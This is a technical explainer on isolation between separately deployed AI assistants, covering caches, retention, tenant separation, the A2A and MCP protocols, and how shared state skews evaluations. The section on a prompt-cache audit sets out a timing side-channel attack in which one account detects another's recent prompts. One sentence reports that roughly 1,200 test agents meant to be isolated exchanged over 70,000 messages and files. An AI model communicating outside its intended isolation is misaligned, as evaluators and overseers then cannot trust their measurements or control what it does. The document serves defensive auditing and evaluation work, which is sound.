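# Sharing information between separately deployed AI systems: architecture, storage and isolation

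## What a deployed model stores and what it forgets

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run their models on servers. People use the models through an app or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests. A deployment is a model together with the servers, software, accounts and stored data that one operator uses to offer it. A platform is one operator's whole service, which may contain many deployments.

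Two deployments normally cannot access each other's conversations, whether they run models from different companies or copies of one model for different customers. This is usually called isolation, which means that information in one deployment, account or run has no path to another. Sharing information between deployments requires an added mechanism, and the choice of mechanism depends on what a deployment stores and for how long.

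Suppose a user is moving a museum's paper catalogue into a database. She tells assistant A that there are 4,000 index cards, that the work must be finished by 14 March, and that she has ruled out scanning because the ink is too faint. The next morning she opens assistant B, which another company runs, and asks it to continue the project. B has none of these details and may well suggest scanning.

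### One request, there and back

When she sends her first message to A, the app passes it from her device to A's servers with a credential that identifies her account. Software on the servers then builds the model's input, called the context, which is all the tokens the model receives for one response. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It is about four characters of English, so "everything must be in the database by 14 March" is roughly a dozen tokens.

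Her sentence comes last in the context. At OpenAI, the context starts with the company's own hidden instructions, followed by definitions of the tools the model may use, the application developer's instructions and the conversation so far. All of this must fit in the context window, which OpenAI defines as the most tokens a single request can use, including input, output and reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a window of one million tokens, or about four million characters, which could hold her afternoon with A many times over.

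The context then goes to a machine that holds the weights, the numbers learned in training. The weights normally stay fixed while a model serves users. Everyone who talks to the same version of A gets answers from the same weights, and her 4,000 cards do not change them.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, set out the two stages of the computation. In prefill the model reads the whole context and computes, for every token and in every layer of the network, a key and a value: roughly, a label by which later tokens can find this one, and the content they take from it. Together these form the KV cache. For a context X of n tokens, the cache C(X) is a table with n rows, one for each token, and d numbers in each row, where d counts the keys and values of all the layers laid end to end. After prefill the model writes its answer one token at a time:

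yᵢ₊₁ = P(yᵢ | C(X) ⊕ C(Y))

Here yᵢ is the latest token, Y is the part of the answer before it, ⊕ joins the two caches end to end, and P is the model's prediction step. Every token the model writes adds a row to the table. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole context for each new token.

A model reads tokens much faster than it writes them, because prefill processes the input tokens together. On a single NVIDIA A100 processor, Fu and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 27 milliseconds to read 170 tokens and 281 milliseconds to write 11.

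The service sends the finished text to her screen and adds the question and answer to the conversation record in her account. The machine that generated the text can then discard the context and process another user's request.

### Why A seems to remember

A minute later she asks A what the deadline was, and A gives the right date. It can do this because the service has sent the model the whole conversation again, with her new question at the end. The weights have not changed since her first message, and the earlier context was used for only one response.

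A request is stateless when the server can answer it using only the contents of the request and the model's fixed weights. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's main interface as stateless, with the developer sending the full conversation history every time. In an example from Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a user introduces himself as Alex, who works on machine learning, the assistant greets him, and he asks what he said he works on. The developer sends all three messages in one request. If the developer left out the first two, the model could not answer the question.

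Anthropic lets developers write the assistant's earlier replies themselves, and the model continues from them as it would from its own. This is useful for the museum because software could put A's replies into B's history where B's own would be, and B would continue from there.

Hidden reasoning is harder to move. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning steps to API users in encrypted blocks, and users send these blocks back with each exchange. For some accounts, the API now returns an error if anything before such a block has changed. OpenAI also returns encrypted reasoning items. A developer can store either company's encrypted reasoning and return it to the company that issued it, but another company's model presumably could not use it.

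Some interfaces keep the conversation on the server. OpenAI offers conversation objects with a lasting identifier, and a developer can also continue from an earlier response by giving its ID. In the second case, the developer sends less, but the model still processes the earlier text, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request.

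If each exchange adds 500 tokens, the twentieth request is about 10,000 tokens long, and the twenty requests together total about 105,000. To avoid reprocessing the repeated text, operators save the KV cache after a response and reuse it when the next request starts with the same text. OpenAI calculates that, at its usual rates for recent models, processing the same opening in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once without caching, compared with 10 times as much if it is fully processed each time.

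This saved cache resembles a memory in that it holds something derived from her words, but it only helps with a request that already contains the same words. The opening must match in full, so a change near the start prevents reuse of everything after it. At OpenAI the cache also sits on individual machines, so if a request lands on a different machine, the model has to do the prefill again. Anthropic states that the response is the same with or without caching. When the cache expires, she loses only time and money, and A still has the deadline as long as the text is sent again.

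### What is left after the answer

Several copies of the catalogue project now exist in different places. Where OpenAI and Anthropic publish a retention period for their APIs, it is given below. Consumer apps have their own rules.

| What | Where | How long | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The operator's model servers | Until the operator retires the model | The operator, or anyone if the operator publishes them |
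| Context | The machine that computes the answer | One response | The model and the software that runs it |
| KV cache | OpenAI: storage attached to the processor; Anthropic: memory | OpenAI: up to 24 hours; Anthropic: 5 minutes or 1 hour, renewed by use | The same model, for a matching request from the same customer |
| Conversation record | The operator's servers, or the developer's own | OpenAI: 30 days for a response by default, no such limit for a conversation object | The account holder |
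| Saved memory | The operator's servers, under an account or project | Usually until the user deletes it | The user, and the model when the service adds it to a context |
| Safety logs | The operator's servers | OpenAI: normally up to 30 days; Anthropic: up to 2 years for flagged content | The operator's automated checks and, in some cases, its staff |

What a provider stores from a deployment depends on the contract, and sometimes on the model. Under a "zero data retention" arrangement, Anthropic stores no prompts or responses after the API returns the answer, except content that its safety systems flag or that the law requires it to keep. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors, however, Anthropic requires 30 days of retention unless it expressly authorises otherwise. OpenAI approves customers for a similar arrangement case by case, and reserves the right to withdraw particular models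 from it. In one variant, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. In another, OpenAI staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

Saved memory is text about a user or project that a service stores and resends as context in later conversations, just as it resends everything else. Anthropic turns it on by default for individual plans and describes it as a change from a stateless chat interface to a collaborator whose understanding grows over time. Only the stored text grows, and the model's weights are the same for the museum as for every other user.

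ChatGPT stores a memory separately from the conversation it came from, so deleting the conversation does not necessarily delete the memory. OpenAI advises users to remove both, along with any files or connected apps that hold the same information. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

### Three pairs that are easy to confuse

People speak of "the same AI" in at least three situations, and the path between the two sides is different in each.

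If she closes the catalogue conversation with A and starts a new one on the same account a week later, A may well bring up the 14 March deadline, because the operator has built a way to carry information between conversations. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember from a looser use of past chats, which does not retain every detail. A could therefore recall the deadline but not the faint ink. Settings can also prevent information from carrying over. ChatGPT's temporary chats use no memory, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, and Anthropic gives each project in Claude its own memory, separate from other projects and from chats outside any project. Anthropic does carry memory between ordinary chats and Cowork, its product for delegating longer tasks, but only when Cowork runs in the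 cloud.

A second museum also uses A. Its requests go through the same weights, perhaps on the same machine a moment later, but its answers should contain nothing about the first museum's cards. Each museum is a tenant, a customer whose data a shared service keeps apart from other customers' data. The separation extends to the KV cache. Anthropic never shares caches between organisations, even when their prompts are identical, and Microsoft does not share them between subscriptions to its Azure cloud. This separation is between paying customers, so a developer with thousands of users is partly responsible for keeping those users apart. OpenAI suggests separate cache keys for them, which help to stop one user from submitting guesses and seeing which ones the cache already holds.

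Platforms A and B have different weights, separate accounts and no shared storage, and neither operator has any routine reason to look for its users on the other's service. Stored data can be separate even when the model's name is the same. Claude, for example, is available from Anthropic and also through Amazon Bedrock, where Anthropic leaves the handling of customer data to Amazon. A customer who uses both may be talking to the same model, but two operators hold the data. The next section covers the reasons for building services this way and cases in which the separation has failed.

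### What a transfer needs

The user can solve her problem in a minute by copying A's summary of the project and pasting it into B. Any automatic version of this transfer must also have a sender that can write, a medium to hold or carry the information, and a receiver that can read from that medium, in a format both systems can interpret. It also needs an address, so that the information arrives in the right place, and permission from somebody with the authority to give it.

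In her case, A writes the summary, her clipboard is the medium, and B reads the summary as part of its context. The format is English, and the address is the message box of one conversation under her account with B. She can give permission herself, unless the cards contain donors' names and the museum has a rule about those.

Most of this sharing depends on her. A model's only output is its reply, so A cannot put the summary anywhere else unless its operator or a developer has connected it to a tool that can. Even if B has such a tool, it may not have permission to open the file. B could easily use A's saved memory, which is plain text, but it lacks the address and credentials to reach it. The KV cache is not even in a format B could use. Anthropic keeps a separate cache for each of its models, so switching between them means processing the entire request again.

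A deployed model can take in new information only through the text in its context, the numbers it computes from that text, or its weights. That leaves four carriers for the information, two of which put it in the context.

- With messages, A or software acting for it sends the project summary to B, which reads it as new input.
- With a shared store, A writes its notes to a file system, database or document collection, and B reads them when it needs them, perhaps weeks later.
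- With internal state, A's operator exports numbers such as the KV cache and B's operator loads them directly, which between different models requires a conversion like the one that Fu and colleagues trained a small network to perform.
- With training, an operator adds A's text to the data from which B's weights are learned, so that whatever B picks up about the catalogue becomes part of the model that all of B's users share.

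## Why separate deployments are assumed to be isolated, and when they are not

Information passes between assistant A and assistant B only if somebody sets up one of the four carriers, and people who use either service usually assume that nobody has. Customers rely on this isolation because operators have promised them privacy. Evaluators rely on it when they run a model many times and count each run as a separate observation.

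Several barriers support the assumption that separate deployments are isolated. Software enforces some of them, and others are only promises. All have gaps, many of which the operators describe in their own documentation.

### Fixed weights

The model's weights stay fixed during use, so nothing the museum types can reach another customer through them until the operator trains the next version. After that, isolation depends on what the operator has agreed to leave out of the training data.

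OpenAI has not trained on data sent to its API since 1 March 2023, unless the customer opts in. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google needs a customer's permission or instruction before it trains or fine-tunes a model on that customer's data. Google also sells its Gemini models through a separate developer service. The training commitment for that service, in *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*, covers only paid use, so someone who tries the free version with real data can't rely on it.

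Fixed weights also make copies of a model behave alike. Two copies that have never exchanged anything will often give the same answer to the same question, because they learned from the same data. Someone comparing the answers could mistake the similarity for evidence of communication.

### Stateless requests

Stateless requests keep conversations apart, but operators also sell features that store text on purpose, and some of these are on by default.

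Google's Interactions API, which manages conversations on the server, stores prompts, responses and conversation state unless the developer sets "store" to false. AWS also leaves this option on by default in its version of OpenAI's Responses API. Turning it off there does not guarantee that nothing remains, because with some models, data may still be kept for safety review where the customer cannot retrieve it. AWS tells customers who need a guarantee to change a separate retention setting to "none".

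Other features, including OpenAI's conversation objects and the session transcripts in Anthropic's Managed Agents, keep text until somebody deletes it. An agent is a model running in software that lets it use tools and take several steps towards a goal, so a transcript can include files and search results as well as conversation.

Stored text of this kind still belongs to one customer. But if the museum runs two assistants under one account, and both have the credentials and the conversation's identifier, the second may be able to continue the first one's conversation. The museum might want this, but it can't then describe the two assistants as isolated.

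### Separate storage and caches

Software keeps each tenant's stored data separate by checking a credential before it returns a record. The protection depends on how much data that credential can access. Anthropic lets an organisation divide its work into workspaces and limit an API key to one of them. If a key doesn't have this limit, the developer's program names a workspace in each request, and the request succeeds if the key's user or service account has access to that workspace. A software company that gives each museum its own workspace, but serves them all with one key that lacks this limit, relies on its own code to name the right workspace every time.

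Prompt caches have boundaries of their own. The providers' 2026 rules all prevent reuse between customers, but they define a customer differently.

| Service | Who can reuse a saved cache | Where the operator keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | One organisation, within one processing region | Memory, or encrypted storage attached to the processor | Up to 24 hours |
| Anthropic's Claude API | One workspace | Memory | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour, then prompt deletion |
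| Google's Gemini Developer API | One project | Memory | Up to 24 hours |
| Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | One project | Memory, and for supported models encrypted durable storage when memory is full | Up to 24 hours |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | One subscription | Memory, or storage attached to the processor | Up to 1 hour after last use, or 24 hours with extended retention |

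For Google's services, the table describes only automatic caches. Gemini developers can also create caches manually and choose how long they last.

Changing cloud provider can change which deployments share a cache. On Anthropic's own API, two departments with separate workspaces do not share a cache, but on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies, caches for the same Claude models are separated only between organisations. Departments that move from the API to Bedrock could therefore start sharing a cache without anyone realising that the move affects privacy.

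None of these boundaries separates the users of a single application, so a developer who serves 300 museums through one account has to keep each museum's data separate.

### Network limits

A model that can only write a reply has no network access of its own, but an agent may have extensive network access. Operators usually run agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment on a server, and use a firewall or proxy to control which outside addresses the agents can reach.

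This barrier is only as good as its list of permitted addresses. If two agents can edit the same document or comment on the same web page, one can leave text there and the other can read it. The firewall will let both connections through because each is allowed on its own.

Developers can also misread a setting. OpenAI's web search tool has an option that limits it to stored pages, but the preview versions ignore this option and behave as if live internet access were on. A developer who checks the setting in one version and then deploys another could have a live connection even though the configuration file has it turned off.

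Once data leaves through a permitted tool, another company's rules apply to it. OpenAI points this out for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Many of these servers belong to third parties with their own retention policies. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its web fetch tool, since a page's publisher may keep the URL the model requested.

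Two runs can share information without using the network. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer containers, which are temporary workspaces where a model can run code and save files. OpenAI keeps the files until the container expires or someone deletes it, and Anthropic can keep container data for up to 30 days. If a developer reuses a container for a second run, the model may find notes saved during the first.

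### Contracts and retention

Unless customers hold the encryption keys, an operator can technically read most of the data it stores. Its contract limits what it may do with that data, and a customer can sue over a violation but is unlikely to notice one from outside.

By default, OpenAI keeps safety logs for 30 days, while Google keeps the prompts, added context and outputs of the Gemini API for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. Authorised Google employees may read flagged content during that time. If Google approves a Gemini Developer API project for zero data retention, it removes the content and identifying details before writing the log.

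"Zero data retention" has exceptions, often because of a single feature. If a developer lets Gemini consult Google Search, Google stores data for 30 days, and the developer cannot turn this storage off. On the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the storage lasts up to three days. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review, regardless of the contract's retention terms.

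Anthropic handles the exceptions in two ways. If a zero-retention customer uses a feature outside the arrangement, such as batch processing, which keeps data for 29 days, the API accepts the request and the feature's own retention period applies. For organisations that have enabled Anthropic's controls for HIPAA, the US law on health information, the API generally rejects ineligible features with an error. The second method seems much safer to me-

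 or at least it leaves less for the customer to remember.

Operators have also begun to look for misuse across many requests, which requires some link between them. Anthropic gives this reason for its 30-day rule in *Covered Models*, which lists the models the rule applies to. The list grew from two models in June 2026 to six by November. OpenAI makes the same argument in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previews a system called Private Safety Processing. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reports that the system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts or responses. Anthropic plans a comparable option that lets customers hold the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control.

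Monitoring of this kind doesn't put one customer's text into another customer's context, so customers remain isolated from each other. They are not isolated from the operator, which learns something about each of them.

A contract can also allow data to pass between companies. One of AWS's retention modes lets Bedrock keep customers' requests and responses and share them with the model's maker. AWS requires this mode for certain models. Anthropic states that data retained on Bedrock for its Covered Models stays in AWS's environment. A customer who chooses a cloud service to keep data away from a model's maker therefore has to check the rule for each model.

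### Data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits how an organisation can reuse personal data, even where a contract is vague. Under the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5, an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not process it further in a way incompatible with them. To judge whether a new use is compatible under Article 6, the organisation must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the people it concerns, and the safeguards.

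Suppose the museum's cards include donors' names, which the museum collected to keep a record of gifts. Using A to type up the cards probably fits that purpose. It would be very hard to argue that the purpose also covers A's operator giving the names to B's operator to improve B.

The GDPR also distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. Here the museum is the controller. Anthropic describes itself as the data processor for its own API, while on Bedrock the cloud provider is the processor. A processor that decides to use the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the GDPR's basic principles.

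Much of the catalogue project falls outside this law. The number of cards, the deadline and the faint ink are not personal data, so only the contract and ordinary confidentiality rules protect them. The law does not stop the museum from ordering a transfer itself. It also gives individuals a right to move some of their own data, which a later section covers.

### Commercial interest

The operator of system A has no obvious reason to help a rival, system B, by handing over A's users' projects, and a leak could drive customers away. This is probably why people expect rival services to be separate even if they have never read a contract. But no provider document can guarantee that separation, and the incentive to maintain it can change when two companies become partners.

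But operators have some incentive to share caches between customers. OpenAI discounts reused input tokens by up to 95%, which gives some idea of how much work a cache match can save, and a cache shared by all customers would produce more matches. Several providers shared caches this way until researchers measured it in 2024.

### What the cache audit found

A saved cache makes a matching request faster, and a customer can measure the difference. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this difference to test 17 API providers in September and October 2024.

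The experiment used two users, a "victim" and an "attacker". The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times, so that the provider would store it if it cached prompts at all. The attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and timed the response. For comparison, the attacker also timed responses to entirely new prompts. Using random letters made an accidental match practically impossible, because two such prompts have less than a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of sharing their first 15 tokens.

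To remove the time that a model spends writing, the researchers limited each answer to one token. They collected 250 timings of each kind and compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = maxₜ [F_match(t) − F_new(t)]

Here F_match(t) is the share of possible matches that returned within time t, and F_new(t) is the same share for new prompts. If the provider has no cache, the two curves should be about the same. Gu and colleagues reported caching only when a gap as large as the one they saw would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. They used a stricter limit when they ran several tests on the same service.

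The researchers first tested for caching with a single user, then tested for sharing across wider boundaries only where they found it. Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache between different customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected a model that turns text into numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's Claude shared caches only within an organisation, as their documentation stated.

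The leak let an attacker learn that somebody had recently sent a prompt with a particular opening, but only if the attacker guessed the opening first. Detection worked fairly well for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more and fell to chance as prompts became very short. Gu and colleagues also considered extracting an unknown prompt one token at a time but couldn't make it practical, because a single wrong guess breaks the match and each guess may itself enter the cache, which spoils the next measurement. They thought prompts that fill private details into a known template might be easier to attack.

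The audit could have missed some caches. Its timing test did not detect DeepSeek's cache, even though DeepSeek documented the cache and reported how many tokens it reused. Those token counts confirmed that the cache was separate for each user, but for other providers, a negative timing result doesn't prove that there was no cache.

The researchers reported their findings to the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed the affected model before the paper came out. Anthropic has since narrowed sharing on its own API from the organisation to the workspace. The current rules in the table above are the providers' own statements, and the 2024 measurements can't confirm them for newer models with longer cache lifetimes.

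OpenAI and Anthropic both report the number of cached tokens with each response. Inside an organisation, an application that passes this figure on to its users could reveal a match without them having to time responses.

### Software faults

The cache audit required somebody to go looking. In March 2023, ChatGPT users saw other people's information without trying to.

OpenAI explained the fault in *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023). ChatGPT's servers kept user information in Redis, a fast data store, and reused a pool of connections to it. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply could stay on the connection and go to the next request that used it, possibly from another user. The bug was in an open-source library, and a change OpenAI made on 20 March caused many more cancellations than usual.

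The bug, which did not involve the model's weights, let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, possibly the first message of a new one. OpenAI also found that it might have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

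A later case involved a tool instead of a chatbot. Asana, which makes project-management software, launched an MCP server in May 2025 so that customers' AI assistants could read and update the customers' projects. In June it found a bug that could have let users of the server see data from other organisations. Asana took the server offline for almost two weeks and said that about 1,000 customers were affected. The fault was in a server that many customers' assistants shared, so a customer's data could have been exposed even if its model provider had strict retention rules.

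### When test runs are not independent

For evaluators, shared information can ruin a result even if none of it is private. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 100 times on a task and it succeeds 50 times. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the success rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the evaluator would report 50%, plus or minus 10 points.

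Now suppose that the runs come in groups of m, and that runs within a group can share answers. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two runs in the same group, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Each run now varies together with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The n runs are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

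independent observations. With 100 runs and a 50% success rate, this gives:

| Who shares | Correlation ρ | Worth in independent runs | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | ±10 points |
| Groups of 5 | 0.25 | 50 | ±14 points |
| Groups of 5 | 1 | 20 | ±22 points |
| All 100 | 0.01 | 50 | ±14 points |
| All 100 | 0.1 | 9 | ±32 points |

A weak correlation among all runs can do more damage than complete copying within small groups. At a correlation of 0.1, most pairs of results would look unrelated to anyone comparing them by eye.

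Sharing can also change the success rate itself. If an agent that solves a task 20% of the time alone is run in groups of five, where any success reaches the other four, the evaluator would measure a success rate of about 67%, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds (1 − 0.8⁵). More runs would not correct this, because they would only make the estimate of the group's success rate more precise. If the evaluator knows about the sharing, it makes sense to count each group as one observation and report the result as the group's.

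Using the same weights for every run does not cause this problem when an evaluator is measuring how often one particular model succeeds. A KV cache shouldn't cause it either, since the model still writes a new answer each time. Gu and colleagues did see tiny differences, in the fourth or fifth decimal place, between cached and uncached outputs of OpenAI's search model, but these did not carry an answer from one run to another. A cache that stores finished answers and returns them for similar questions would cause the problem. With one of those between the evaluator and the model, 100 runs could all return the same answer.

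In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test, all meant to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

### What an operator must check

In the ChatGPT and Asana cases, the shared component was ordinary software outside the model. Isolation is therefore a property of the whole system, including every component that two deployments share, and an operator can't establish it by examining the model or one database. Before claiming that two deployments are isolated, it should check at least the following:

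- **Shared components.** The operator needs a list of everything that both deployments use, including connection pools, queues, logs, tool servers and monitoring systems.
- **Credentials.** No key or service account used by one deployment should open the other's data. An unrestricted key needs particular attention.
- **Caches.** The operator should find out who can reuse an entry and test this from two separate accounts. It should also look for caches of finished answers in its own software.
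- **Stored state.** Conversations, saved memories and containers can all outlast a run. For an evaluation, each run should start with none of them.
- **Network access.** Two agents should not both be able to reach a place where one can write and the other can read, even if each needs the address for a legitimate reason.
- **Retention and training.** The contract has to cover the exact model, feature and cloud service in use, including any right to share data with the model's maker.
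- **Actual behaviour.** The operator should place a harmless marker in one deployment, look for it in the other, and repeat the test after software changes. For evaluations, it should also search the logs for contact between runs before counting them as independent.

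## Sending messages from one AI system to another

The museum's user herself finds B, copies A's summary into it and brings back the answer. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for delegating work from one agent to another, lets software do this instead. Its first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026.

Suppose B's operator offers B over A2A as a cataloguing agent, and A's operator lets A contact outside agents. The user asks A to get a work plan for the card catalogue from B. In A2A's terms, A is the client and B is the server.

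*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces the A2A standard to four objects. An agent card describes an agent and how to reach it. A message carries content from one side to the other. A task is a unit of work with an ID and a current state, and an artifact is what the task produces.

### Finding B and choosing an interface

A's software first requests B's agent card, a file at the fixed path `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on B's web domain. It can also get the card from a registry or its own configuration. The fixed path only helps if A already knows B's domain, so A2A doesn't solve the problem of finding a good cataloguing agent among thousands.

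The card is written in JSON, a text format made of named fields. It lists B's name, its skills, the kinds of content it accepts and returns, the credentials it requires and the optional features it supports. A's model may read the list of skills to decide whether B suits the job, though these are only what B's operator claims. Ghumare advises developers to leave the card public and require credentials only at the address that accepts work, because a new client can't discover an agent whose card it can't read.

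The card also lists B's interfaces. Each entry has an address, an A2A version and a binding, which is a way of encoding A2A's operations for the network. The three standard bindings are JSON-RPC, gRPC and HTTP with JSON, and all of them must offer the same functions. B's operator lists the interfaces in order of preference, and A's software uses the first one it supports.

A must state its A2A version with every request. If it doesn't, B has to assume version 0.3, which dates from 2025, and will return an error if it supports only 1.0. B's operator can avoid this by offering both versions in the card.

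### The message

A's software now sends B a message like this one:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-001",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Plan the data entry for our card catalogue. There are 4,000 cards, and everything must be in the database by 14 March. Do not suggest scanning, because the ink is too faint."},
      {"data": {"cards": 4000, "excluded": ["scanning"]}}
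    ]
  }
}
```

This message is under 500 bytes. Its content is in the parts, each of which holds exactly one of four things: text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. The second part repeats two facts from the first in a form that software can read without a language model.

The role "ROLE_USER" means only that the message went from client to server. B may well treat the message as a user's request even though no person wrote it, so B's operator needs to know who sent it and how far to trust it.

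B's server checks A's credential, then B's software puts the content into the context of B's model. A2A has no rules for adding content to the context. The model then processes A's text like anything else in its context.

B can answer a simple question with a message of its own, which ends the exchange. For longer work it creates a task and returns two identifiers, one for the task and one for the wider conversation, which A2A calls a context. (This is a label for related tasks and messages, and is different from the context that a model reads.)

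### From task to artifact

A task in version 1.0 is always in one of nine states.

| State | In the catalogue task |
|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | B has accepted the request |
| WORKING | B is preparing the plan |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | B needs an answer before it can continue |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | B needs authorisation, perhaps to open the museum's spreadsheet |
| COMPLETED | B has finished the plan |
| FAILED | B has stopped because of an error |
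| CANCELED | B has stopped because A asked it to |
| REJECTED | B has declined the work |
| UNSPECIFIED | The state is unknown |

Suppose that partway through the task, B needs to find out how many people will type. It moves the task to INPUT_REQUIRED and attaches the question. A can answer from what the user has already told it, or ask her. A then sends the answer in a new message with the same task ID, and B resumes work.

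When B finishes, it marks the task COMPLETED and returns the plan as an artifact, which is made up of parts, like a message. The plan could be text, with a link to a spreadsheet of daily targets.

An agent should put anything important in the artifact. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* warns against relying on messages for critical information, because a client that loses its connection may miss some messages, and the server doesn't have to keep them all. If B mentions only in a progress message that it has assumed two full-time typists, A might receive the plan and never learn about the assumption.

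B returns an error if A sends another message for a completed task. If the user later wants a plan for three typists, A starts a new task under the same context identifier. B can use that identifier to find the earlier exchange if B has kept it. Under the specification, operators may delete old contexts and should document when they do.

### Waiting for the result

By default, A's request stays open until the task finishes or B needs something from A. This works for a five-second answer, but Ghumare blames it for many timeouts on longer jobs. A can instead ask B to return the task at once and continue in the background. It is safer to set the option explicitly, because the specification contradicts itself. One passage requires an immediate return in every case, and another makes waiting the default.

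If A doesn't wait, it can follow the task in three ways.

With polling, A requests the task's state from B at regular intervals. If the task takes d seconds and A polls every p seconds, A sends about d/p requests and receives the result an average of p/2 seconds after the task finishes. A 20-minute task polled every 30 seconds takes 40 requests, with an average delay of 15 seconds. Polling every 5 seconds reduces the delay to 2.5 seconds but takes 240 requests. Polling is the easiest method to build, and it works when A is behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections.

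With streaming, A keeps one connection open and B sends each update as it happens. This suits a user who is watching the plan as it develops. If the connection breaks, A can subscribe again and will first receive the task's current state, but it may not receive the messages it missed. Several clients can subscribe to the same task, and B must send them all the same events in the same order. Two deployments with access to one task could therefore both receive B's results without contacting each other.

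With a webhook, A gives B a web address, and B posts an update there when the task changes. A task with four updates needs four posts, whether it takes a minute or a week. A must have a server that B can reach, which a program on the user's laptop usually doesn't have. B has to try each delivery at least once and may retry, so A must handle duplicates and also check that each update belongs to a task it expects.

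Polling always works. Streaming and webhooks are optional, and B's card shows whether it supports them. I expect most developers to start with polling for the catalogue plan, since nobody needs the plan within a second.

### What stays hidden

A2A treats agents as opaque to each other. Neither receives information about which model the other runs, what it has in memory, which tools it uses or how it plans the work. A receives only B's card, the task's states and whatever B returns.

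B receives only what A puts in the message, plus the identifiers and credentials needed for delivery. If A's model had left the faint ink out of its summary, B could have suggested scanning again, even though A still had the user's explanation in its own conversation record. B could request more detail from A, but only if it inferred that something might be missing.

Opacity makes it easier for rival companies to connect their agents, since neither has to reveal how its product works. It also limits what A can check. A can see that the plan contains no scanning, but not whether B passed the museum's details to another agent. That depends on B's operator and its contract.

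Even this narrow exchange requires B's operator to run an A2A server and accept A's credential, A's operator to allow the connection, and the museum to agree to let the information leave A.

### How MCP differs

MCP connects an AI application to tools and data, while A2A connects one agent to another. If the museum's database has an MCP server, A's model can get a list of the server's tools and the inputs each one takes, and A decides which tool to call and when. With A2A, A sends B a goal and B decides on the steps. The two protocols are often used together, and B might well use MCP to reach its own tools while carrying out A's task.

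The difference has narrowed a little since an MCP extension called Tasks began letting a server answer a tool call with a task that the client checks on later, much as in A2A.

MCP changed considerably in its revision of 28 July 2026. Under the previous version, a client that called a tool over the web first sent a message identifying itself, and the server could reply with a session ID. The client then had to include this ID in every request, which tied the client to the machine that had issued the ID unless the operator built shared storage for sessions.

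The new version has no sessions. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any of the server's machines can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This resembles the stateless model interfaces described earlier.

A server can still keep state between calls, but it has to give the client an explicit handle. For example, when A starts an import into the museum's database, the server creates the import and returns the identifier "import-27" as part of the tool's result. When A adds a card, its model includes "import-27" in the call so that the server can add the card to the right import.

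This makes the state visible to the model. A session ID travelled in a request's headers, which the application's software handled and which normally never entered the model's context. A handle is ordinary text in that context, so the model can reason about it, use it with another tool or, in principle, include it in an A2A message to B. B could then continue the same import if it can reach the same server and the server accepts its credentials. Someone investigating whether two deployments share data can also search both sets of logs for the handle.

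The model sees only the handle, and the 4,000 records behind it stay on the server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a second way to carry state, for when a server needs an answer from the user in the middle of a call. The server returns its question with a block of encoded state, and the client sends back the answer and the block when it retries the call. In one MCP example, the block decodes to a step number and a list of three files. The client's software can return the block without showing it to the model.

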